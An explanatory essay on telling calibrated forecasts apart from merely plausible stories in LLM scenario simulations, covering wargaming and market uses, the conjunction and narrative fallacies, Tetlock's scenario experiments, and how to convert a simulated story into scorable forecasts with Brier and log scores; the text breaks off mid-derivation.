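# Telling calibrated prediction apart from plausible narrative in LLM scenario simulations

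## What does an LLM scenario simulation claim about the world?

In a scenario simulation, one or more large language models (LLMs) write an account of how events would unfold from a given starting point or decision. LLMs are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They learn from enormous collections of text and produce new text on request. Military planners, companies and emergency managers now use these simulations to explore what might follow from a move in a crisis, a new service or an evacuation plan.

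A forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain makes one kind of claim, and anyone can check many such forecasts by counting how often it rained. An LLM's story about the next year and a half might describe something that could happen, the thing most likely to happen, or what a particular decision would bring about. The text could be the same in all three cases, so the wording alone doesn't show which is meant.

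### A charge on cars

Suppose a city is considering a charge on cars entering its centre, and an official asks a model what would happen in the first 18 months of the charge. The model writes two fluent pages. In this account, traffic falls within weeks. Shopkeepers lose customers who used to drive in, and by autumn they are protesting outside the town hall. A retailers' association then sues the city, arguing that the council rushed its public consultation. With the case unresolved and an election approaching, the council reduces the charge.

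Nothing in the two pages looks wrong. Each group has a reason for what it does, and anyone who follows local politics has seen something like each step. But the official may still know no more about this particular city than before reading them.

### Stories, role-play, repeated runs and probabilities

The official used the simplest kind of simulation, in which one model writes one story. A model's output is partly random, so a second request might produce an account with no court case, and a reader who sees only one version cannot tell which parts would have changed.

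Another method assigns the roles to different models, or to several copies of one model. One plays the mayor, another the retailers and another the judge, and their exchanges produce the story. *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (Breaking Defense, 2025) describes one such system, SAGE, which the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) developed for American defence and intelligence agencies. In its basic form, SAGE simulates a National Security Council meeting with chatbots in some or all of the seats. Chatbots can also play foreign governments, enemy leaders and the umpire who decides how each side's plan turns out.

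A third way of working is to run many games and look for patterns. SAGE's users can run hundreds in days because the chatbots play so fast. Suppose the official does the same with the car charge, and a court case turns up in 60 of 100 runs. That 60 percent describes what this model tends to write when given this request. It becomes a forecast about the city only if someone shows that frequencies in the runs match frequencies in the world.

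A forecasting system leaves out most of the narrative. The official asks whether anyone will challenge the charge in court within a year, and the system returns a probability, say 35 percent, with a paragraph of reasons. The reasons may read much like the story, but the probability is a specific claim that an observer can compare with the outcome.

### Three purposes and their tests

According to *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026), policymakers use simulations to explore interventions, rehearse scenarios and forecast outcomes. A slightly different division is more useful for checking a simulation: exploring what could happen, predicting what will happen, and predicting what a given action would change.

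SAGE is a tool for exploring. "The goal isn't to find 'the answer'," Andrew Mara, APL's head of national security analysis, told Breaking Defense. Mara wants outliers that no human would have considered, and recurring patterns that people should then think through. His colleague James Miller admitted that the all-chatbot games tend to go off the rails, but argued that even the crazier outcomes give a human user something to think about. That is a fair defence of a tool for exploring, because a game in which an ally closes its airspace is worth playing if it prompts planners to work out what they would do, even if no ally ever does it. Such a tool should be judged by whether planners considered anything they would otherwise have missed, and whether the future that arrived resembled any they had prepared for.

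A simulation that claims to predict should be judged on a dated record of many forecasts, compared with what happened. The startup Aaru simulated the nearly 2 million people who voted in New York's mayoral primary, using agents built from data such as card purchases and food-delivery orders. Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune that the simulation came within 2,000 votes of the final count. That is evidence of foresight only if Aaru put its figure on record before the count, and one election cannot show that the next forecast will be as accurate. The polling company Gallup is more cautious about using simulated people for measurement. It studies their responses but will not use them in its published estimates of what a population thinks.

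Other users want to know what an action would change. The American pharmacy and health company CVS Health (2026) tries out messages, customer journeys and service designs on simulated patients before real patients see them. The firm Simile supplies the simulated patients, which draw on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 people. Simile's *The Simulation Company* describes the ambition as being able to "preview the effect before triggering the cause."

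A claim about an effect is harder to test than a plain prediction. Traffic in the invented city might drop by 10 percent after the charge begins, exactly as the model wrote. But if a jump in fuel prices cut traffic by 10 percent in every neighbouring city as well, the charge may have done nothing, which would make the claim about its effect false even though the prediction came true. The difficulty arises, as Luo and colleagues point out, because nobody observes the counterfactual, the course events would have taken under the other choice. CVS Health can partly get around this by sending a new message to some customers and the old one to others, and it says it uses the simulations to decide which ideas to test in the market. A city with one centre has fewer ways to make such a comparison.

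### Possible, plausible, probable, accurate

Four words do a lot of work in discussions of scenarios, and writers often slide from one to the next.

An outcome is *possible* if nothing known rules it out. Some systems check this automatically. In GenWar, APL's other wargaming tool, a chatbot only translates a planner's plain-English request into inputs for a conventional military simulation, which rejects nonsense. Mara's example was a chatbot landing 16 aircraft on the moon. The check removes impossible wars but not those that are physically feasible and very unlikely.

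A story is *plausible* if it hangs together and fits what a reader expects. Plausibility therefore depends partly on the reader, so a transport economist and a shopkeeper may disagree about whether the official's two pages are plausible without either having a fact wrong. The oil company Shell separates plausible from possible in the notes to *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026). Its Horizon scenario assumes that the world tries to hold warming to 1.5°C and describes how that might happen. Shell says that Horizon's assumptions about the energy system could be technically possible today but are "not necessarily plausible."

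The *probability* of an event is a number between 0 and 1, and it means little until someone specifies the event and its deadline. "The council cuts the charge within 18 months" is specific enough to have a usable probability, but "The policy runs into trouble" is not, because nobody has said what would count as trouble.

Accuracy depends on what happens, so reading a scenario can't establish it in advance. A single story is accurate to the extent that its events take place. The accuracy of a forecaster who gives probabilities is measured over many forecasts. Part of it is calibration, which means, for example, that about 80 percent of the events given an 80 percent probability happen.

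A scenario can easily have some of these properties and lack others. The most likely future for the city may be a dull one in which some people grumble, nobody sues and the charge stays where it is, but that makes a worse story than protest, lawsuit and retreat. An improbable story can also come true, which makes it accurate but doesn't change how improbable it was beforehand. Researchers have not always distinguished these properties in their own tests. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) reviewed earlier work on simulations with LLM agents and found that evaluators had typically looked at internal qualities such as coherence or plausibility, and had paid less attention to whether anyone could use the results.

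### Where scenarios came from

People were writing stories about the future for decision makers long before LLMs. Herman Kahn developed the practice in the 1950s as a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked for the military. He wrote as if looking back from the future. The magazine strategy+business credits the name "scenarios" to Leo Rosten, one of Kahn's acquaintances in the film world. In the 1960s, two planners from Shell sought Kahn out. One of them, Pierre Wack, worked for the company's French arm and later ran the department that made scenarios famous in business.

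In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack explained the method and argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right. The world often stays much as it was, so managers come to rely on forecasts, which then fail at the turning points, when a whole strategy is at stake. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent. Wack thought that better technique would not fix this, and that planners should accept uncertainty and help managers understand the forces at work, so that the managers would revise their own picture of the business.

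That aim explains some scenarios that would make no sense as forecasts. In 1972 Wack's team wanted Shell's managers to see that an oil supply crisis was coming, so it wrote a scenario in which supply stayed ample and showed what this would require. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30 percent in any one oil province, and very low in all of them together. Producing countries would also have to be happy to deplete their oil to suit their customers, and there could be no war or accident, because no spare capacity would remain. The team called this the "three-miracles" scenario. Its improbability made it useful, because it showed managers what they had to believe if they expected business as usual.

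Yet Wack's team did make a prediction. By 1973 they regarded a steep rise in oil prices as already determined, in the way that heavy rain on the upper Ganges determines a flood downstream some days later. They did not know when it would come, how large it would be or how governments would respond. "But we knew it would happen," Wack wrote. The 1972 scenarios had put the disruption in 1975, and it came in the autumn of 1973. Wack, who led the work, wrote this account twelve years later, and hindsight may have made it more definite. Even so, it qualifies the slogan that scenarios are not forecasts, because the storylines, though not forecasts themselves, rested on one.

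Later users of scenarios have kept the slogan. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) calls scenarios coherent and credible stories, as opposed to projections, predictions or preferences, and "coherent and credible" more or less means "plausible". RAND, Kahn's former employer, attaches a similar warning to two recent scenarios of an economy transformed by AI.

### How exploration turns into prediction

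Readers soon lose sight of the warning that a scenario is not a prediction. On 22 February 2026 Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published an essay in the form of a memo from June 2028, a device Kahn had also used. In it, AI has replaced so many office workers that consumer spending has collapsed. Its writers say that people wrote it, so it is not an LLM simulation, but it shows what can happen to any scenario. The preface, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction." A day later the headline of Invezz's *Citrini research* (2026) had the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, dropping 38 percent by June 2028. Share prices fell that week, and Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay may have contributed. The trading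 firm Citadel Securities then used economic data to rebut the essay, as if it were a prediction, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

The essay included the 38 percent figure because a memo from 2028 needs figures to be convincing. Such a figure looks exactly like a forecast once a headline quotes it without the preface.

Scenario writers can blur the distinction between a scenario and a prediction. Shell warns that its 2026 scenarios are not predictions of likely events and may include remote possibilities. Yet the same page lists as a key message that the scenarios indicate net-zero carbon dioxide emissions are "likely," with the timing uncertain. Three scenarios that one company chose to stretch its managers' thinking don't establish that an outcome is likely, particularly when one of them assumes from the start that the world pursues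 its climate goal.

The slide into forecasting can be harder to notice when the output is a number about the effect of an action. Li, Das and Shirado spent 16 months with a university's emergency team, building a simulation of its graduation ceremony with about 13,000 agents. An LLM decided what each agent would do and say, and ordinary rules moved them around the stadium. The researchers say explicitly that the work is meant to support planning, not to forecast, and much of its value was in planning. For example, the emergency team used recordings to train volunteers. But in the simulation, opening one more exit also cut the time for 80 percent of the crowd to leave by 23.0 percent, while moving the coordinators around made little difference. The emergency team sent the exit proposal for a formal feasibility review.

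That 23.0 percent is a prediction of what an action would change. To support it, members of the team compared the simulation with a real ceremony in May 2025, where people strolled out in good order and looked for their families, and judged that the simulated crowd moved in a similar way. An exit close to the worst congestion is a sensible idea with or without a model, but a drill with the exit open and then closed would be better evidence of how much it helps in an emergency than this resemblance is.

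### What could the official check?

Suppose the invented city goes ahead with its charge. Eighteen months later the official takes out the two pages and tries to mark them.

The court case is easy to check, because either someone filed one or nobody did. The cut in the charge is nearly as easy, though people could disagree about whether a discount for residents counts as a cut. "Traffic falls" is harder. The official needs to know which streets, which months and what to compare them with, and as written, even a fall of half a percent would make the sentence true. The protest prediction is too safe. Some shopkeepers will object in almost any city that charges drivers, so getting this right is weak evidence that a model can forecast.

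The official cannot check the causal links between the events at all. In the story, the council cuts the charge because of the lawsuit and the election. If the lawsuit happens and the cut follows, the official can confirm the order of events but not why the council acted. The claim that the charge reduced traffic can't be checked either, because there is no second city centre without the charge to compare. And if the two pages alarm the council into dropping the plan, none of the story can be tested.

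It is also unclear how to score the scenario as a whole. If traffic falls and the shopkeepers protest, but nobody sues and the charge stays, half the predicted events have come true. The model gave no probability for any of them, so the official cannot tell whether the lawsuit was meant as a near certainty or as an unlikely event that made a better story.

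## Why does a detailed story seem more likely than it is?

The two pages about the car charge depend on six steps. Traffic falls, shops lose customers, shopkeepers protest, retailers sue, the case drags on towards the election, and the council cuts the charge. Suppose each step has an 80 percent chance and, for simplicity, that the steps are independent, so one happening doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance that all six happen is 0.8 to the power of six, or about 26 percent, so the story as written is unlikely even though each step is likely.

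Real steps are rarely independent. Retailers who have already protested, for example, are more likely to sue. If each step has an 80 percent chance once all the earlier ones have happened, the whole story still has a 26 percent chance. If each step instead has an 80 percent chance overall and the steps tend to happen together, the story could be more likely than that, but never above 80 percent, because a story cannot be more probable than its least probable step (the conjunction rule). Adding a detail can therefore lower a story's probability or leave it unchanged. A seventh step with an 80 percent chance after the first six would lower this story's probability from 26 to 21 percent.

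But the extra step may well make the story seem more likely to a reader. If the model had written only that the council would cut the charge, the official would have wondered why. The lawsuit and the election give a reason.

Even the most likely course of events becomes improbable when someone describes it in enough detail, because many others differ from it only slightly. A story's low probability is therefore not a fault in itself. The mistake is to judge the probability of the story, or of its ending, by how persuasive the story is. The council could also cut the charge without a lawsuit, so a cut is at least as likely as the whole story, and the official has to estimate the chance of a cut separately.

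### An invasion of Poland

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether professional forecasters follow the conjunction rule. Their 115 participants were attending an international forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

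One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension that year. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more.

The invasion and the suspension together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension could also happen without the invasion. Yet the group that read about both events gave an average probability of 0.47 percent, while the group that read only about the suspension gave 0.14 percent. These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers. Some accounts quote 4 percent and 1 percent, which come from an earlier version of the experiment.

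Both groups thought a break very unlikely. Their estimates differed by only a third of a percentage point, but that difference is proportionally large. A company reserving money against the risk would set aside more than three times as much after reading the longer version.

Each forecaster in this experiment saw only one version, so none gave two contradictory answers, and the error shows up only when the groups are compared. Tversky and Kahneman thought this design might be closer to everyday reasoning than a side-by-side comparison. It is certainly closer to the official's position, because someone who receives a scenario doesn't usually get the bare outcome to compare it with.

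The same design produced the same pattern for other events. Students put the chance of a flood in North America drowning more than 1,000 people in 1983 at 2.2 percent, while other students put the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 percent. The forecasters in Istanbul put the chance of a 30 percent drop in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent, and the chance of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 percent. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the gap was smaller for the oil forecasts because such a drop makes people think of a price rise anyway.

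### What a cause adds

The invasion raises the estimate because it gives a reason for the break. Tversky and Kahneman tested the effect of such a link with a simpler problem about a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey. They asked 115 students which was more probable: that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. 58 percent chose the second answer, which breaks the conjunction rule. In another version, the person over 55 was a different man, Mr. G., whose age had nothing to do with Mr. F.'s heart. Errors fell to 29 percent, although the separate facts were as likely as before.

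Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked the possible conclusions of the investigation by likelihood. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent ranked it above his being a drug addict. The share was 50 percent when the conclusion was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police." The motive rules out revenge, self-defence and every other reason for the killing, so it can only make the statement less probable.

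Tversky and Kahneman concluded from several problems of this kind that a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted. The retailers' complaint about a rushed consultation fits that description well. It explains the lawsuit, councils do rush consultations, and the official may not have thought of it.

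Their explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together. A break in relations would have been quite likely if the Soviet Union had invaded Poland. People anchor on that higher probability and adjust down from it too little.

Expert knowledge did not prevent the error. In a test with practising physicians, some could directly compare a very unusual symptom alone with the same symptom paired with a typical one. On average across the problems, 91 percent of them ranked the pair as more probable.

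A story made of likely steps also draws attention away from the ways it could fail. Each failure may be unlikely, and there may be too many to list, but together they can be more likely than success. In 1994 the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average, or 48.6 days if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 55.5 days on average, about a week longer than their average worst-case prediction.

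### Do people misunderstand the question?

The best-known conjunction problem concerns Linda, who is 31 and outspoken and was active in social causes as a student. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students which statement about her was more probable, 85 percent chose "bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller."

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig objected that this might not be an error. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or supported by evidence, and the description does support the idea that Linda is a feminist. Other students might take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. In either case, they would be giving a sensible answer to a different question.

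Some of the original results are hard to explain as a misunderstanding. When the plain option was changed to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement," 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When asked which they would rather bet on for an imaginary $10, 56 percent chose the feminist bank teller. The Poland result is even harder to explain this way, because the forecasters gave percentages and nobody saw a second option that might have changed the meaning of the first.

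But even if Gigerenzer and Hertwig are right about Linda, their explanation doesn't remove the problem for people who use scenarios. When asked how probable a simulation is, a reader who takes "probable" to mean "plausible" will report how plausible it is, and a decision maker may then treat that answer as a forecast.

Their stronger point is that people make this error less often when asked about frequencies, as Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found. In a version of the heart-attack problem that asked for percentages, 65 percent of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When the question was how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25 percent made the error. It fell to 11 percent when students first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Some later experiments found no such improvement, so the size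 of the benefit seems to depend on the problem.

Counting also helps with repeated runs. If the official runs the simulation 100 times, the runs with both a lawsuit and a cut cannot outnumber the runs with a cut. The counts will therefore satisfy the conjunction rule, though they may still be wrong about the city. For a single event, such as a break between two particular governments, a forecaster has no real group of 100 to count and has to imagine one.

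### The narrative fallacy

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer and former options trader, described a different error in *The Black Swan* (2007), which he called the *narrative fallacy*. People have trouble looking at a sequence of facts without imposing an explanation that links them. Explanations make facts easier to remember, but they do harm when they make people feel they understand more than the facts justify.

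Writers on forecasting sometimes confuse the narrative fallacy with the conjunction fallacy, but either can occur without the other. The official would commit the conjunction fallacy by saying in advance that a lawsuit followed by a cut in the charge is more likely than a cut, with or without a lawsuit. Anyone can spot that error from the two probabilities, without waiting to see what happens. If the retailers sue, the council cuts the charge, and a reporter concludes from the order of events that the lawsuit caused the cut, the reporter commits the narrative fallacy. The reporter hasn't broken any rule of probability and may even be right about the cause, but is more confident than the evidence justifies.

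One error can still make the other more likely. People who have learned from last year's newspapers that lawsuits make councils back down will find the same sequence convincing in a model's scenario for next year.

### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Picturing a story's ending can make it seem more likely, even without an added cause. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

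In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just won the championship. According to Kitzmann and Mistele's *The Availability Heuristic*, they were University of Pittsburgh students and the team was their own. Those who had imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season match, but the two groups' predictions of the team's results over the season did not differ. Also explaining the imagined outcome made no further difference in either experiment.

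Carroll's interpretation was that people judge an event likely when it comes to mind easily, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter similarly found in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Imagining it also influenced what they later agreed to do. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors gave more weight to the claim that a DNA match was a coincidence when they could easily imagine other people who would match.

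Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and attributed the effect to people temporarily assuming that an outcome is true in order to imagine or explain it. They then ask how well it accounts for what they know. The assumption changes how they see the problem, how they weigh evidence and what information they look for, which puts the alternatives at a disadvantage. Koehler argued that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. A request to "suppose the charge has been running for a year" is such a task.

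This explanation also fits Carroll's finding that explaining added nothing to imagining, since both begin with the same assumption. It suggests writing down a probability before reading the simulation, as a precaution. If the probability rises afterwards, the official can ask which fact about the city justified the change. There may be one, such as a legal deadline that the official had missed and the simulation mentioned.

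### Listing the ways something can happen

A story can also raise a probability estimate by spelling out possibilities that a shorter description already includes. People tend to give "death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" a higher probability than "death due to an accident," even though both describe the same event. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

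For a hypothesis H and its alternative A, the judged probability of H is

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s is the support a person finds for each description, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. Suppose the official finds 2 units of support for "someone challenges the charge in court" and 6 for "nobody does." The judged probability is 2 out of 8, or 25 percent. Now the question becomes whether retailers, residents, a motoring group or anyone else will challenge it. The event hasn't changed, but each name brings a reason to mind. If support rises to 4, the judged probability becomes 4 out of 10, or 40 percent. The units are invented, but the direction of the change is what the theory predicts. Spelling out the ways that nobody might sue would push the figure back down.

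In the Poland problem, adding the invasion narrowed the event, so a higher estimate had to be an error. Unpacking an event into a list that ends with "or anyone else" leaves the event unchanged, so either figure might be right. If the official had forgotten about the motoring group, 40 percent could be the better estimate. The inconsistency shows that the wording affects the judgment, but it doesn't show which wording to trust.

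The theory also predicts that when people judge the parts of an event one by one, their estimates for the parts will usually add up to more than their estimate for the whole. Tversky and Koehler found this effect, and it was stronger for probabilities than for frequencies. Their model does not fit every judgment. It implies that people's estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

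### Tetlock's experts

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock ran scenario experiments on people who forecast politics for a living, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The book's main study followed experts' predictions over about two decades. Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs," who interpret events through one big theory, and "foxes," who draw on many ideas and criticise their own. The foxes forecast better than the hedgehogs but did worse in the scenario experiments.

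Tetlock asked political experts to imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent, as they should. Afterwards, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on Econlib (2006), every outcome seemed more likely to them, and their probabilities for Canada added up to 158 percent on average.

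Dividing each probability by 1.58 would make them add up to 100 percent, turning a 30 percent chance into 19 percent, but it wouldn't restore the experts' original views because the exercise didn't inflate every probability equally. According to Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, the inflation was larger for scenarios of change than for the status quo, and more detail increased it. Experts in the main study already tended to overestimate the probability of change, so the stories made that error worse.

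Specialists were more affected than "dilettantes," the educated professionals Tetlock compared them with, and foxes were more affected than hedgehogs. Foxes who specialised in the country in question were affected most. Specialists can think of more ways for Quebec to leave Canada, and foxes are willing to take each of them seriously. When Tetlock pointed out that the totals made no sense, hedgehogs tended to return to their earlier numbers, while foxes tended to move towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise.

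The exercise may also have made forecasts less accurate, but this is less certain. Caplan's Econlib summary reports that participants raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, and concludes that openness reduced accuracy. LeCompte calls the evidence for this limited. That seems the better reading, because each country had only one future to compare with the forecasts, and a shift towards change would have looked right if Canada had broken up. The 158 percent is stronger evidence of confusion, because it was impossible whatever happened.

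### The scenario planners' reply

Scenario planners have a reason to accept vivid alternatives that seem somewhat more likely than they are. Their clients usually arrive too confident in a single expected future, as Shell's managers did before the oil crisis, and the alternatives are meant to reduce that confidence.

Considering other scenarios can correct overconfidence by too much. Suppose a manager gives steady growth a 90 percent chance and, after reading three other scenarios, gives it 70 percent and the others 30, 30 and 28 percent. Scaling the four estimates to total 100 percent lowers steady growth to 44 percent. If steady growth continues about 80 percent of the time, the manager's estimate was 10 points too high before the exercise and 36 points too low after it. Tetlock's results also suggest that the exercise has less effect on the people who need it more, since hedgehogs were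 more overconfident than foxes but changed their estimates less.

Scenario planners have a stronger case when they make no claim about probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on a probability, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate one. Forecasters also lack a reliable alternative for rare, high-impact events. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright found fundamental weaknesses in expert judgment, statistical methods and prediction markets, and concluded that scenario planning was problematic as well.

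People who know how events turned out tend to remember their own forecasts as more accurate than they were. LeCompte reports that scenario exercises about actual past conditions partly corrected this error in experts' memories. But when the experts imagined alternative histories, their probabilities again added up to well over 100 percent.

Some training in scenarios seems to help. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting programme that Tetlock later helped to lead, some participants received less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes this as a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their forecasts. The scenario course taught them to examine assumptions, identify driving forces and consider best and worst cases. It also taught that the probabilities of all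 the options must add up to 100 percent, the rule Tetlock's experts had broken. It is therefore hard to credit the improvement to the stories alone, but the result suggests that scenarios are safer when the people using them have to keep their probabilities consistent.

In all these experiments, people wrote the scenarios or imagined them on request. Readers probably respond similarly to an LLM's story, whether or not the model makes the same mistakes, because a plausible cause comes to mind just as easily whoever supplied it. That is an inference, and the Poland design would be a good way to test it. One group of officials would read only that the council cuts the charge within 18 months, another would read the model's two pages, and both would estimate the probability of a cut. If the second group's estimate were higher, the researchers would still need to check whether the pages contained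 useful information about the city or only a better story.

Tetlock and J. Peter Scoblic have since suggested a way to keep the stories and limit the damage by attaching a cluster of forecasting questions to each scenario. According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), they would choose questions that forecasters can answer soon and whose answers help show which scenario is coming true. For the COVID-19 pandemic, one question was whether an effective vaccine could reach people by the following spring. For the car charge, one might be whether a retailers' association files a claim within three months of the first payment.

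## How can a simulated story be turned into forecasts and scored?

The two pages about the car charge contain no probabilities and hardly any dates, so nobody can score them as they stand. But the official can rewrite their claims as questions with definite answers. Each question needs a deadline, a measure, a rule for settling it and a probability. The official records these before anyone knows the outcome, scores the probabilities once the answers are known, and compares the result with the score of a simple rule of thumb.

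### From sentences to questions

The story might include the sentence "Shopkeepers lose customers who used to drive in." Like "traffic falls", it gives no place, date or baseline, so two honest judges could disagree about whether it came true.

They could settle this version: "In the fourth to sixth months of the charge, the city's pedestrian counters on the five main shopping streets will together record at least 5 percent fewer people than in the same months a year earlier." The official should also decide in advance what happens if a counter breaks, for example that the question is void.

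*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, Foreign Affairs, 2020) describes a test for the wording of forecasting questions. A clairvoyant should be able to answer the question without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails this test, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

The new question is about people on pavements, while the story was about drivers who stopped shopping. If bus passengers replace the missing drivers, the original sentence could be true and the forecast could still be wrong. A survey of shoppers would be closer to the original meaning, but it would cost more and have to start before the charge does.

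The other claims need the same treatment:

| In the story | As a question |
|---|---|
| Traffic falls within weeks | In the third month, will cameras at the boundary count at least 10 percent fewer cars per weekday than a year earlier? |
| Shopkeepers protest by autumn | Before 30 November, will the police or the main local newspaper report a protest against the charge by at least 100 people? |
| A retailers' association sues | Will one file a court claim against the charge within 12 months of the first payment? |
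| The case drags on | If one files a claim, will the court still have given no final judgment on election day? |
| The council cuts the charge | Will the standard daily charge for a private car be lower after 18 months than on the first day? Discounts for residents don't count. |

The question about the court's judgment is a conditional forecast, so it is void if no association sues. The table leaves out all of the story's causal claims because questions like these can't test them.

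The official should extract all the checkable claims, or fix a rule for choosing among them, before the events happen, because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the claims that came true. It also helps to add a few questions about things the story never mentions, such as traffic in the suburbs just outside the boundary. Otherwise the score won't reflect what the simulation missed.

Someone other than the forecaster should decide how each question resolved. This is slow with hundreds of claims, so researchers often use an LLM with a search engine instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such system got 1 to 5 percent of the answers wrong.

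### Probabilities and a baseline

The official can get a probability for each question by asking the model, asking a different model or a person, or calculating the share of repeated runs that contain the event. The scoring is the same for each method. The record should include the date, the exact questions, the probabilities, and the model and instructions that produced them, and it should be stored where the official can't edit it later.

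The official also needs a baseline, a forecast that anyone could make without a simulation. For a yes-or-no question, this is usually the base rate. If 3 of 20 comparable cities cut their charge within 18 months, the baseline for a cut is 15 percent. Choosing which cities are comparable takes judgment, so that choice belongs in the record too. For a quantity such as traffic, the baseline might be last year's figure or a continuation of the recent trend.

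Baselines like these can be hard to beat. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) had 24 LLMs forecast events in simulated worlds, which the researchers could replay 1,000 times to find the true probabilities. In an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate from other simulated cities on questions about events that were neither nearly certain nor very unlikely. None beat it on similar questions about the strategy game FreeCiv. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because the base rate drew on how other games had ended, while the models saw only a report on the current one. But a city official can often use such a base rate too, by looking up what happened in other cities.

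### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score for one forecast is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Zero is perfect, and answering 50 percent to everything always gives 0.25.

Suppose that traffic falls and the shopkeepers protest, but the shopping streets stay busy, nobody sues and the charge stays as it was. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

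| Event | Model | Baseline | Happened? | Model's score | Baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic down 10 percent | 85% | 70% | Yes | 0.0225 | 0.09 |
| Fewer people on shopping streets | 60% | 30% | No | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Protest by 100 people | 75% | 60% | Yes | 0.0625 | 0.16 |
| Retailers sue | 30% | 20% | No | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Council cuts the charge | 25% | 15% | No | 0.0625 | 0.0225 |
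| **Average** | | | | **0.12** | **0.08** |

The baseline wins, so the official would have done better to look up other cities than to ask the model. But the result depends on a single row, because the model would have won by 0.06 to 0.08 if the city had no pedestrian counters. Five claims about one city are also far too few to rank two forecasters.

The table also shows that a reader who took the story literally, treating all five events as certain, would score 0.60, much worse than a reader who gave each event a 50 percent chance.

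The *log score* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, an 80 percent forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't. Some researchers leave out the minus sign, so higher scores are better.

The Brier and log scores differ most for extreme probabilities. Suppose a disaster happens after one forecaster gave it a 1 percent chance and another gave it 0.01 percent. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 0.9998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The log score is therefore more useful to a planner who cares whether the risk of a catastrophe is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. However, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite log score if it happens, and no later success can offset that.

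That makes mistakes in settling the questions more serious. Paleka and colleagues point out that if some recorded answers are wrong, a forecaster can get a better log score by staying away from 0 and 100 percent. If a random 2 percent of the answers are wrong, the best forecast for an event that is certain to happen is 98 percent.

### What a proper scoring rule guarantees

Both scores are proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and as strictly proper if any other forecast gives a worse expected score.

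For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p expects a score of

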